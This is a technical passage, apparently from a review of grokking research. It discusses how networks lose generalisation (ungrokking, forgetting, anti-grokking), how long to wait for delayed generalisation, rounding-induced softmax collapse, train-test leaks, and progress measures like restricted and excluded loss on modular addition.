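Changing λ changes the size of this difference but not its sign, so the theory still predicts the same solution. If λ is zero, there is no difference, and the theory gives no reason to expect ungrokking. In the experiment, the curves of test accuracy against subset size were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, as they were for most of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks the group tested.

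The different starting points may explain why ungrokked networks kept about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while semi-grokked networks needed about 2,000 to reach that level. An ungrokked network starts with a rule learned from the full table, whereas a network with random starting weights has to learn the rule from limited data and may learn a less efficient version, which needs more examples before it can compete with stored answers. Varma and colleagues found some support for this explanation, since all the ungrokking runs ended with a lower training loss than networks trained from random weights.

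### Forgetting: weight decay that destroys the rule

Doshi and colleagues observed forgetting in experiments with 35% wrong labels. With weight decay of 15, the network still had the rule when training ended after 2,000 steps. With weight decay of 20, test accuracy also reached 100% and training accuracy levelled off near 65%, but both then fell to chance as the weights shrank towards zero.

At the learning rate of 0.01 used here, weight decay of 20 removes a fifth of every weight at each step. The rest of the training update has to replace what weight decay removes, and this becomes harder as the weights shrink. Each hidden neuron in this network squares its input, so its contribution to the output has the form

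W × (U + V)²,

where U and V are its weights for the two numbers and W is its weight for one of the answers. Halving all the weights reduces the output to an eighth. The gradient that could restore U, for example, is proportional to the prediction error times W × (U + V). For a given error, if all the weights fall to a tenth of their size, this gradient falls to a hundredth, while the amount removed by weight decay falls only to a tenth.

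Doshi and colleagues offer a similar heuristic explanation. They add that a network that has learned the rule is especially vulnerable to forgetting it because its prediction errors, and therefore its gradients, are already small. Networks that had only memorised seemed immune. Forgetting occurred only with adaptive optimisers, which rescale each weight's update according to its recent gradients. They argue that with plain gradient descent, the weights would settle where the gradient and weight decay balance. They saw no forgetting with cross-entropy loss, or with ReLU neurons, which do not square their input.

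A log of training accuracy is enough to distinguish forgetting from the other two ways of losing the rule. A network that forgets no longer fits even the correctly labelled training examples, so it is not overfitting.

### Anti-grokking: the same data for much longer

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit, for 10 million steps, or about 2 million passes through the images. They multiplied the usual starting weights by eight, which makes delayed generalisation more likely, and used no weight decay in the main runs.

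Training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Test accuracy then rose sharply, peaked at around 1 million steps and fell to about 50% by the end. Prakash and Martin report in their later paper on random matrix theory that a final checkpoint scored 99.2% on the training images and 50.33% on the standard set of 10,000 test images. The network had lost much of its ability to recognise new digits, but it still scored well above the 10% expected from guessing.

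The network's mistakes were also strongly biased towards the digit 5. When given random noise with the same average brightness and variance as the images, it almost always answered 5, with nearly constant confidence. Some of the weight patterns in its first layer had also come to look like digits. Prakash and Martin had earlier interpreted such patterns as memorised prototypes, but their later paper only describes them, without inferring a single mechanism.

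Prakash and Martin found that, with weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dipped slightly after its peak and then stayed close to that peak for a long time. Weight decay therefore made the drop in accuracy much smaller but did not eliminate it.

The later work added two more tasks. One was modular addition with 113 possible answers, using a one-layer transformer. The other used an eight-layer model in the style of GPT-2, an early language model, and invented facts about 2,000 entities. Some facts take one step, such as "Anna's mother is Beth" and "Beth's employer is the bank". Others combine two of these, such as "the employer of Anna's mother is the bank". The model trained on all the one-step facts and many of the two-step ones, and was tested on two-step facts it had not seen.

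Prakash and Martin report that the GPT-2-style model learned to combine facts and later lost a substantial part of that ability, while training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. For the other two tasks, they give the average test accuracy in each phase. The MNIST figures come from a separate experiment that varied the size of the starting weights.

| Task | Before generalisation | After generalisation | Late in training |
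|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, different starting weights | 49% | 89% | 62% |
| Modular addition | 40% | 97% | 68% |

The averages before generalisation are not at chance, which is 10% for MNIST and below 1% for modular addition. The MNIST network's training accuracy averaged 73% in that phase, so much of the phase came before the network had fitted its data. The modular addition network had fitted its data, but its test accuracy varied widely between checkpoints, probably because accuracy was already rising at some of them.

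Prakash and Martin wrote in the abstract of *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* that test accuracy falls back to chance. Their average for modular addition, which is 68% in both this paper and the later one, contradicts that. Run D's fall to 1% is therefore much more severe than the average drop they measured.

The evidence is ten runs on MNIST and two each on modular addition and the GPT-2-style model. The decline came at different times in different runs, but always after the network had generalised. Two runs are too few to estimate how often such a decline occurs or how large it usually is.

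### Is anti-grokking a new phase?

Prakash and Martin give two reasons why anti-grokking is not ungrokking: the training data stays the same, and the loss of generalisation occurs without weight decay, which Varma's explanation requires. The first reason is strong. The second applies only to some runs, because the GPT-2-style model used weight decay of 0.001 and the MNIST network showed a small decline even with weight decay of 0.01.

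The direction of the weight decay effect is a better argument that circuit efficiency alone does not explain the decline on MNIST. If 1,000 images were below the critical dataset size, storing the answers would take smaller weights than a general solution. Adding weight decay should then have pushed the network towards stored answers and increased the loss, but it reduced the loss.

Anti-grokking also differs from forgetting. In the MNIST runs without weight decay, the weight norm kept growing, and the network still classified nearly all the training examples correctly.

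Researchers had already seen networks lose abilities in similar ways. Varma and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues on transformers that first learned to use information in their input and later relied on answers stored in their weights. This shift happened in transformers trained without weight decay, but those trained with it remained good at using their input. Varma and colleagues also saw an unexplained rise in test loss in one of their own modular addition runs, about 14 million passes after test accuracy had reached 100%. The data had not changed during that run.

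In classical overfitting, too, predictions on new data improve and then get worse as training continues. Prakash and Martin describe anti-grokking as a classical overfitting phase that follows grokking. They add evidence that this phase can come long after delayed generalisation, including on modular addition, where every training answer is correct and an exact rule exists.

Anti-grokking is therefore a distinct behaviour, but the evidence does not show that it is a regular third phase of training. The researchers assigned the phases by looking at the accuracy curves, so a lower average in the last phase partly results from how they defined it. All the experiments also come from the same two researchers. In the closest result from another group, Janati and colleagues observed modular-addition networks collapse after grokking. This supports the point that generalisation can be temporary, but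 it does not replicate anti-grokking, because training accuracy fell as well.

### Starting weights, rounding errors and the optimiser

Prakash and Martin varied the starting scale to test whether the unusually large starting weights in the MNIST experiment caused the later decline as well as the delay. The timing changed, but the decline still occurred. The weight norm early in the MNIST experiment was 17.5, while the standard starting weights for a network of this shape have a norm of about 11.7. The reported results therefore appear to come from weights scaled up by about 1.5 instead of 8. If so, the decline does not require eightfold scaling, although the scaling may affect the size of the decline.

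Rounding errors are an unlikely cause in the MNIST runs. The network used 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits, and minimised squared error, so it avoided the rounding problem that Prieto and colleagues identified in calculations of probabilities. Rounding is harder to dismiss for the GPT-2-style model, which trained in mixed precision, using less precise numbers for some calculations. Repeating that run in higher precision would test whether rounding was the cause.

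The optimiser is a more plausible cause. The MNIST network and the GPT-2-style model were both trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of its recent gradients. When a network has almost perfectly fitted its data, the gradients become very small, but this division can keep the updates large. Small irregularities in the gradients may then keep moving the weights. Varma and colleagues mention earlier work by Thilak and colleagues, who proposed "slingshots", spikes in the loss during long training, as a cause of grokking without weight decay.

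The MNIST network shows some signs of such a disturbance. Its training accuracy fell from 100% to a final 99.2%, which is eight errors on the 1,000 training images. Prakash and Martin also found a weight of about −14.8 in the first layer, where no starting weight exceeded about 0.29 in magnitude, even after the eightfold scaling.

A single bad update cannot explain this. With a learning rate of 0.0005, AdamW typically changes a weight by at most about that amount per step, so a weight of −14.8 would take roughly 30,000 steps in the same direction. The damage also persisted. When Prakash and Martin trained the final network for another 3,000 passes without any intervention, test accuracy rose only from 50.33% to 50.75% and training accuracy stayed at 99.2%.

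These results are compatible with a slow drift or with many separate disturbances. Researchers could test whether the optimiser or the training objective causes the fall in test accuracy by restarting from the best checkpoint with plain gradient descent or a much lower learning rate. If test accuracy still fell after the training loss had decreased by a comparable amount, AdamW would be a less likely cause.

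### Why this is the clearest case of harm

Anti-grokking allows the most direct comparison with an earlier checkpoint, because the network, training data and test set stay the same and only the amount of training differs. In modular addition, the extra training reduced average test accuracy by 29 percentage points while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

The comparison is less direct for ungrokking because the researchers removed most of the training data between the two checkpoints. The earlier network had also trained on the pairs later used as the test set, which gave it an advantage. Forgetting makes predictions worse on the same data, but the network also stops fitting the training examples, so fitting them does not cause the harm.

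Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score slightly exaggerates any later decline, but this cannot explain declines as large as those seen here. With 10,000 test images, chance variation in an accuracy near 50% is only about half a percentage point. Test loss also worsened in all three tasks, reaching a minimum and then rising as accuracy declined.

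## What learning curves can and cannot settle

Run D is identifiable from its test accuracy, which peaked and then fell, but runs A, B and C look the same because their test accuracy has been flat from the start. With more training, run A's test accuracy would eventually rise, but no finite amount of training can prove that a flat run will stay flat. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* when they try to define the opposite of grokking.

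Their practical solution is to predict when a run should generalise and to stop it if it is late. From many runs on the same task, they fitted the formula

generalisation step = a × r^(−γ) + b,

where r is the fraction of the table in the training set and a, b and γ are constants. They then give up on a run that has not generalised 1,000 steps after the predicted step. This rule takes account only of the amount of data, so it could stop a run that is slow for another reason, such as weak weight decay.

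### How long to wait

Kataria estimated how the wait depends on four settings at once. The study covered 384 combinations of task, network width, amount of data, learning rate and weight decay, each run once, and 28 of the runs broke down during training. For the 297 runs that generalised within the budget of 150,000 steps, Kataria obtained

T ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64).

Here T is the first step at which test accuracy exceeds 95%, H is the width of the network, D is the fraction of the table in the training set, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Halving D multiplies T by 2^2.04, or about 4.1. Halving the weight decay multiplies T by about 1.6, halving the learning rate by about 1.4 and halving the width by about 1.2.

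If the formula applied to run A, training on 60% of the table instead of 30% would bring generalisation forward from about step 120,000 to about step 29,000. Training on 15% would delay it to about step 490,000, but this prediction is much less reliable because Kataria tested nothing below 30%, and with so few pairs the network might be in the same position as run C.

The formula explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of T (R² = 0.73), or 82% with terms for interactions between settings. Kataria also predicted T for the runs at each value of a setting from the runs at the other values. Depending on the setting, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and the worst tenth were wrong by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4. To catch at least nine in ten of the runs that will generalise, an experimenter should therefore wait about three times as long as predicted.

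Nearly all configurations generalised with weight decay of 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did with weight decay of 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below about 1, the memorising solution is stable and generalisation is suppressed however long training lasts. The study's own results contradict this, because some configurations with weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 generalised in all five repetitions. A lower success rate within 150,000 steps could simply mean slower learning.

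Long waits are also likely near a real boundary between A and C. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the grokking time can be predicted exactly in simple models, but that training close to a critical point can produce long transients. A fixed training budget is therefore least informative for runs near this boundary.

### Predicting the delay from the weights

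*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* uses measurements from the run itself. It proposes that, up to a constant factor,

delay ≈ (1/γ) × ln(V₁/V₂),

where V₁ is the squared weight norm when the network has fitted its data, V₂ is the squared norm after generalisation, and γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks per step. For plain gradient descent γ is ηλ, and for AdamW the study measured about 1.4 times that.

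For addition modulo 97, the average values of V₁ and V₂ were 4,297 and 307, so the logarithm of their ratio is 2.64. With the measured rate of about 0.00145, the formula gives a delay of about 1,800 steps, while the average delay was 950. The study lists a prediction of 1,322 steps, which corresponds to a rate of 0.002. This discrepancy rescales all the predictions by about the same factor, so it hardly affects the reported correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured delays across 49 runs, but it does affect how long an experimenter should wait.

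The study also offers a stopping rule, which estimates γ and V₂ from the first 100 steps after the network has fitted its data and recommends training for 1.5 times the predicted delay. In 60 runs the mean error was 34.6%, and 57 of the predictions were too long. But all 60 runs used the same settings, and their delays varied by only about 19%, so predicting the average delay every time would probably have been more accurate. The test included no runs with random labels. Weights may also shrink after a network fits random labels, and if they do, the formula would predict generalisation for run B.

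The two studies disagree about how much the learning rate affects the delay before generalisation. Kataria's formula implies that a 20-fold reduction makes the delay about 4.5 times as long. In the norm-based study, the same reduction raised the average generalisation time from 840 to about 100,000 steps, a factor of nearly 120. The studies used different networks and ranges of settings, so a formula fitted to one family of networks may not hold for another.

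### Larger networks and larger datasets

Wider networks generalised slightly sooner in Kataria's runs, yet only the larger networks that Song and Ye tested had a consistent plateau. These results are compatible because Song and Ye's larger networks gained even more speed at fitting random labels than at generalising. The number of passes needed to fit random labels was roughly

12.1 × e^(11.1f),

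where f is the share of the network's estimated capacity that the answers would fill. That is about 3,100 passes when f is 0.5 and about 37 when f is 0.1. A larger network can therefore have a longer plateau and still learn the rule sooner, so the length of the plateau is a poor measure of how hard the rule is to learn.

Song and Ye extrapolated their measurements to larger tables and predicted that, for primes above about 168, no network of any size would consistently show a plateau. For the primes 197 and 199, no network size they tested showed a plateau in every one of the ten repetitions.

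More data can also lengthen the delay before a network generalises. On the tables of alignment scores described earlier, So and colleagues found that networks reached 98% validation accuracy in the fewest updates with a dataset of intermediate size and needed more updates with larger ones. They did not find this slowdown for three-digit multiplication.

The comparison depends on how time is measured. So and colleagues used 160 examples per update, so a network with more data made fewer passes through it in the same number of updates. When they counted passes, networks with larger datasets were faster. Kataria's networks used the whole training set at every step, so each step was a full pass. This difference doesn't fully explain the conflict, because in Kataria's formula the total number of examples processed also falls as the dataset grows, whereas on the alignment task it eventually rises.

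So and colleagues suggest that small samples contain chance patterns that help a network get started. They tested this with rows of 20 cells, each 0 or 1, where a cell's next value is 1 if its two neighbours differ and 0 otherwise. In randomly chosen rows, one neighbour alone gives no information about the answer. They trained other networks only on rows with 13 to 15 ones, where a single neighbour gives a clue. With larger datasets, these networks needed substantially fewer updates than those trained on randomly chosen rows to reach 98% accuracy on the same validation set of randomly chosen rows.

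### Runs that end too soon

A run that stops before it generalises is censored, meaning the experimenter knows only that its generalisation time exceeds the training budget. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before some patients have fallen ill. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) explains that survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, uses these partial records instead of discarding them.

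Discarding them can reverse a comparison. Suppose an experimenter tries two settings, with ten runs each and a budget of 50,000 steps.

| | Setting X | Setting Y |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that generalise | 10 of 10, all at step 20,000 | 2 of 10, both at step 5,000 |
| Mean over successful runs | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Mean with 50,000 for each censored run | 20,000 | 41,000 |
| Median | 20,000 | Above 50,000 |

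The mean over successful runs makes setting Y look four times as fast, although most of its runs fail. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the number of successful runs, the mean over those runs, and the mean over all runs, counting each failed run as 50,000 epochs. The last figure is a lower limit on the true average wait, because the failed runs would have taken longer than 50,000 epochs.

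That study also records relapses, in which test accuracy falls back after crossing the threshold. But most of its standard sweeps stopped once training and test accuracy had both exceeded 99%, so they could not show a later drop in test accuracy like run D's. Its fixed-horizon runs continued to epoch 50,000, so they could show such a drop.

Other studies leave censored runs out of their averages. The means in So and colleagues' study describe only the runs that reached the threshold, as they state. Song and Ye discard runs that do not finish within the budget. Kataria leaves 59 slow or failed runs out of the formula, many of them with weak weight decay, so the formula probably understates how much weak weight decay lengthens the delay.

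Kataria also fitted a survival model to all 356 completed runs, and the settings had effects in the same directions. The model ordered pairs of runs correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But this type of model assumes that every run eventually generalises, so it cannot estimate how many never would.

Stopping training too early can also make grokking appear absent across a range of settings. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, for example, the failures at weight decay of 0.01 came from runs of only 15,000 steps, but the slope of the study's fitted line implies a wait of roughly 118,000 steps at that setting. The three runs that generalised with weight decay of 2 took about 44,000 steps on average, so they would probably not have generalised within 15,000 steps either.

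Some researchers select runs by their outcome, which also limits their conclusions. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) began with 1,000 runs on one task. 177 runs ended with at least 95% test accuracy, 105 of those also had a long plateau and a sharp rise, and the study analysed the first 30. This selection is reasonable for studying how a clear transition happens, but readers can infer little from the results about the other 895 runs. The requirement for high final accuracy would also exclude any network that learned the rule and then lost it.

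### When rounding stops the learning

A plateau can persist because rounding has removed the signal that would end it. To turn logits into probabilities, a classifier uses the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Let m be the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the combined logits of all the other answers. Then

probability of the correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

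loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)).

The cross-entropy loss is always above zero in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers keep only about seven significant digits, so a computer can round it to zero. For example, if the correct answer has a logit of 9 and the two wrong answers have logits of −9, the loss is log(1 + 2e^(−18)). The second term is about 0.00000003, and adding it to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and so is the gradient that would raise the correct logit.

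Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues call this softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025). They trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough training data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when the collapse set in. The collapse came later with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. When the networks trained on only 40% of the addition table, the collapse came before test accuracy had improved, and using 64-bit numbers did not help.

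The researchers then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. Networks trained on the same 40% of the table now generalised, still without weight decay. As a further check, they set the gradient for the correct answer to zero, and this stopped generalisation much as the collapse had.

The logits become so large because, once a network gets every training example right, minimising cross-entropy keeps scaling up the outputs without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues found that after this point the updates largely followed the direction that scales up the weights, especially in the later layers. When they removed that part of each update, one network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps without first overfitting. They conclude that this scaling causes both the delay and the collapse, and that weight decay helps by counteracting the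 scaling.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) keeps the ordinary loss and changes only how the computer calculates it. The new method never adds a small number to 1 before taking the logarithm, so the gradient stays nonzero. The paper also calculates the margin at which the standard method fails.

| Number format | Margin at which the gradient disappears |
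|---|---|
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | About 5.5 |
| 32-bit | About 16.6 |
| 64-bit | About 36.7 |

Even with weight decay, the margin can exceed these limits. Weight decay balances the AdamW updates at a margin of about ln(1/ε), where ε is a small constant in the optimiser. With the usual ε of 0.00000001, this margin is 18.4, just above the limit for 32-bit numbers. On addition modulo 31, the standard calculation reached an average test accuracy of 94% with these settings, while the corrected one reached 100%.

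Rounding can also undo generalisation that has already begun. When the margins of all the training examples exceed the limit, the gradients almost vanish, and so does AdamW's running measure of their size. If a few examples then drop back below the limit, AdamW divides their restored gradients by a tiny number and makes a huge update, which is the slingshot mentioned earlier. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay, one slingshot cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while training with the corrected calculation reached 85%.

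This result also bears on a proposal for predicting grokking early. Notsawo and colleagues found that a map of oscillations in the training loss over the first 400 steps resembled a map of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. They relate these oscillations to slingshots, which earlier researchers thought almost always accompanied grokking. But when Barron and colleagues removed the slingshots in networks with weight decay, all five repetitions generalised faster. Slingshots are therefore not a necessary sign of grokking, although early oscillations might still help predict it under particular settings.

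An experimenter can check a plateau for softmax collapse by counting the training examples whose computed loss is exactly zero. If there are many, the experimenter can restart training from a saved checkpoint twice, once with the standard loss calculation and once with the corrected one. The two are mathematically identical, so a rise in test accuracy only with the corrected version would suggest that rounding caused the plateau. Barron and colleagues say that the extreme margins that produce these zero losses are uncommon in standard large-scale training, so this check matters mainly for small networks trained long after they have fitted their data.

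### How the choice of measure changes the curve

Test loss can change for thousands of steps while test accuracy stays flat. Kumar and colleagues describe a network that learned modular addition with squared error. It reached perfect training accuracy after about 2,000 passes, when its training loss was about 0.06. By then test loss was already changing, but test accuracy was still zero. Test accuracy rose after 3,000 to 4,000 passes, when test loss fell below 0.06.

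For numerical outputs, the accuracy threshold alone can create a delay, as in Levi and colleagues' linear model. Kumar and colleagues show the same effect in a network trained to imitate another network's outputs. A single run appeared to grok with some thresholds but not others, although its training and test losses fell together throughout.

The exact accuracy threshold matters less when the final rise is steep. When Kataria raised the threshold for generalisation from 85% to 99%, the number of successful runs fell only from 301 to 287, and the exponent for data changed from −2.15 to −1.88. Networks that plateau just below a threshold are more of a problem. Song and Ye set theirs at 98% because some networks stayed slightly above that level for a long time before matching their training accuracy. Small validation sets also limit precision. With the 80 examples that So and colleagues used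 in some tests, a network needed 79 correct answers, or 98.75%, to pass the 98% threshold.

Most plots of grokking use a logarithmic time axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios of time. On an axis from 1 to 1,000,000 steps, steps 10 to 100 take up a sixth of the width, while steps 50,000 to 60,000 take up about 1%, although that interval is more than 100 times as long. Kumar and colleagues warn that a small gap on the right of one of their plots represents a delay of several thousand passes through the training data. The same compression can make a gradual late rise look sudden, so a plot should come with the step numbers at which the network fitted the training data and at which it generalised.

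### Leaks between training and test data

All of these comparisons assume that the test examples are new to the network. If a fraction s of the test set also appears in the training set, a network that has memorised its training data will score about

s + (1 − s) × accuracy on new examples.

With s = 0.3 and 1% accuracy on new examples, the test score is about 31%. The network answers the leaked examples correctly as soon as it fits its training data, so memorisation looks like immediate generalisation. A leak can also hide part of a later drop in accuracy like run D's, because the network still answers the leaked examples correctly.

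Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-duplicates, such as those among the photographs Feldman and Zhang studied, are harder to find. Language-model benchmarks have a similar problem if their questions and answers, or close paraphrases of them, appear in the training text. A sudden improvement on such a benchmark might mean only that the model has recently trained on the answers.

In modular addition, (a, b) and (b, a) have the same answer, so a training set can leak answers to the test set, and it leaks more of them as it grows. In Kataria's addition runs that used 97% of the table for training, about 96% of the test pairs have their swapped pair in the training set. A network could therefore pass the 95% threshold without learning to add, by memorising the training answers and learning only that order does not matter.

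Kataria's division results are a partial control because a/b and b/a generally differ, unlike a + b and b + a. The exponent for data was −2.12 for division and −1.95 for addition. These are close, so the leak probably did not cause the strong effect of data, though it may have shortened some of the addition times.

Notsawo and colleagues describe a table in which the two orders of a sum count as one example, which reduces the number of examples for p = 97 from 9,409 to 4,753. One of their networks generalised after about 7,000 steps with half the data. If that run used the smaller table, it learned from about 2,400 distinct sums, roughly as many as in the mirrored split on which Tian and colleagues' networks failed. In that case, the failure may depend on the training settings as well as on the amount of information.

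A strict split removes leaks but also leaves less information in the training set, so it can change a run from A to C. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the random split and reporting accuracy separately for test pairs whose mirror image is not in the training set. On a plateau, a network that has learned only that order does not matter would score near chance on those pairs.

### Language models that see most of their data once

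The usual comparison of curves is difficult in pretraining, the main stage of training for a language model, because the model sees most passages only once and so never trains for long on a fixed set it has already fitted. Like the correct continuations that Morris and colleagues examined, a low loss on a training passage need not come from memory of that passage.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looked for delayed generalisation in ten evenly spaced, published checkpoints of the language model OLMoE. The study measured memorisation by the loss on samples from the pretraining data. It measured generalisation on benchmarks for mathematics, code, common-sense questions and specialist knowledge, with 10,000 training and 10,000 test samples in each area. It did not use test loss, because loss compares a model's output with a reference text word by word, and a program can be correct without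 matching any reference. That is a good reason to use task accuracy for code, but accuracy brings back the problem of thresholds.

With ten checkpoints, we can tell when an answer becomes correct only to within about a tenth of the training run. The study also focuses on samples that become consistently correct before pretraining ends, and some would do so by luck. If a model guessed independently at each checkpoint on 10,000 four-option questions, it would get about 470 of them wrong at the eighth checkpoint and right at the last two, as if it had learned them late. The number of late improvements is therefore informative only if it is well above what guessing would produce.

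The benchmarks also differ from the pretraining text in content and format, so a gap between the two curves could reflect a harder task rather than a delay in learning from the same examples. A more direct test would measure the loss on a passage just before and after the model trains on it, and track the loss on unseen passages from the same source over the same period. If the loss dropped only on the trained passage, that would indicate memorisation. A later drop on both would indicate that the model had learned something more general.

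## Measures of hidden progress towards the rule

To tell runs A, B and C apart on the plateau, an experimenter has to look inside the network. A progress measure is a number computed from a network's internals that should show learning before test accuracy does. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the term to work by Barak and colleagues (2022) on sparse parities, the task of determining whether a few fixed positions in a long string of 0s and 1s contain an odd number of 1s.

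Researchers make three different claims about such measures. The first is that a measure changes at about the same time as test accuracy. The second is that it predicts generalisation, so that someone who saw only the measure could tell which runs will generalise and when. The third is that the quantity it measures causes generalisation, so changing that quantity would change the outcome. These claims need different evidence. For example, a measure that rises early in every run will rise before test accuracy in the runs that generalise, but its rise doesn't predict which runs will generalise, because it also occurs in those that don't.

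### Adding on a circle

The most detailed measures rely on knowing how a network does modular addition. The numbers 0 to 96 can be spaced evenly around a circle, with a at an angle of 2πa/97. Adding b means turning by a further 2πb/97. For 60 + 50, the total is 110/97 of a full turn, which ends at the same place as 13/97, so the answer is 13 without any extra step.

A network can represent a position on the circle by its two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. Let ω = 2πk/p, where the frequency k is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. The network first looks up the cosine and sine of ωa and ωb. It then combines them using two standard identities:

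cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa) cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) sin(ωb).

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the logit

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b)) cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b)) sin(ωc).

This logit reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. Because cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) are fixed numbers, the final layer can store them as weights, so the last step is only a weighted sum.

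A single frequency gives a very small margin. With k = 1 and p = 97, the correct answer gets a logit of 1 and its neighbour gets 0.998. A network can widen the margin by adding waves of several frequencies, which all peak together only at the correct answer.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues found this method in a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the number after it about −2.

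They checked the explanation by editing the network. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. When they replaced the logits with this sum, test loss fell from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005, so the part of the logits the explanation left out was slightly harmful. In another test, they removed the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines to the final layer. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

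The frequencies differ between networks. Pearce and colleagues found frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26 in a network trained on addition modulo 67. They found variations of the same method in other runs.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these edits into two progress measures. They calculated the network's logits for every pair of inputs and used a Fourier transform to split them into waves. They then defined

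restricted loss = loss when only the constant part and the waves at the key frequencies remain

excluded loss = training loss when the waves at the key frequencies are removed.

Restricted loss measures how well the network would do if it used only the rule, while excluded loss measures how well it could fit the training data without the rule. Stored answers have no regular pattern, so they should be spread over all frequencies, and removing five frequencies should have little effect on them.

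The two measures divided the training run into three phases. Each epoch, or pass through the training set, was a single step in this experiment.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Training loss falls, test loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Both stay flat |
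| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Continues to fall | Levels off | Test loss drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network relied increasingly on the rule for its training answers, so removing the rule did more damage. Test loss stayed flat because the stored answers still interfered with the rule on new pairs. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removed the stored answers and test accuracy rose. The network had therefore been building the rule for about 8,000 epochs before test loss fell. This order fits Varma and colleagues' account of competing circuits.

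Nanda's group also measured how strongly the weights were concentrated in a few frequencies. This concentration rose sharply only during cleanup, as the network generalised, so it gave much less warning than excluded loss did.

### What the two measures should read in runs A to D

The definitions imply the following readings for the four hypothetical runs at step 50,000. Restricted loss is calculated here on the test pairs. A uniform guess has a loss of 4.57.

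| Run | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|
| A: plateau before delayed generalisation | Falling, while test loss is still high | Rising above the training loss |
| B: random labels | About 4.57 or higher | Close to the training loss |
| C: too little data | Close to 4.57, perhaps lower if there are traces of the rule | Close to the training loss |
| D: rule learned, then lost | High if the rule is gone, low if other parts of the network outweigh it | Low if stored answers have replaced the rule, high if the training answers still depend on it |

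To use these measures, the experimenter has to know which frequencies to keep. In run A, these become clear only when the network has largely learned the rule. In runs B and C, they never do. In run D, they can be found from the checkpoint at step 20,000, which contains the working rule, but by then the logged test accuracy has already shown the problem. The measures could still show whether the rule is destroyed or only outweighed, which matters for any attempt to repair the network.

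Keeping all the frequencies would not solve this problem, because it would average the logits over all 97 pairs that have the same sum. In run A, about 29 of those pairs are in the training set, and the network has stored the correct answer for each. Its wrong answers to the other pairs are scattered over many numbers, so the average would favour the correct sum even if the network had only memorised. Restricted loss would then be low because of the training labels, and the same could happen in run C. Keeping five frequencies reduces this effect to about a tenth of its size, which is consistent with the high restricted loss that Nanda's group saw during memorisation.

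Regular waves in the weights do not by themselves show that a network uses the rule. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network without weight decay. It began to generalise and then switched to memorising, but the weights representing its input numbers still formed regular waves. Restricted and excluded loss partly address this problem because they test what the waves contribute to the network's answers.

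### A plateau with almost no warning

Researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished network and then apply it to earlier checkpoints, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. The resulting curve can explain how a network came to generalise, but nobody could have drawn it during training. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general threshold for predicting when test accuracy will change.

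Restricted loss can give almost no warning that a network is about to generalise, even when the rule is known in advance. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang trained networks to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity (both even or both odd). The correct answers form a checkerboard on the 48-by-48 grid of inputs, so the researchers knew the pattern without having to find it in a trained network. They calculated restricted loss using only the average and the checkerboard part of the network's output.

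In the four runs examined, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before ordinary test loss did. With measurements every 25 epochs at this stage, that gave about two measurements of warning. By comparison, in one run on the task, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy around epoch 9,600.

Excluded loss gave no earlier signal, since it kept falling during the plateau and rose only around the time of generalisation. The share of activity in the last hidden layer that followed the checkerboard also stayed near zero until then. Lin and Wang had selected runs with a long plateau and a sharp rise, so other runs on this task might give more warning. But run A is this kind of run, and a restricted loss that stays high does not show that such a run will fail. Their networks' response to brief changes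 in weight decay changed much earlier, which suggests that something was developing that the two losses did not reflect.

### Norm, sparsity, entropy and complexity

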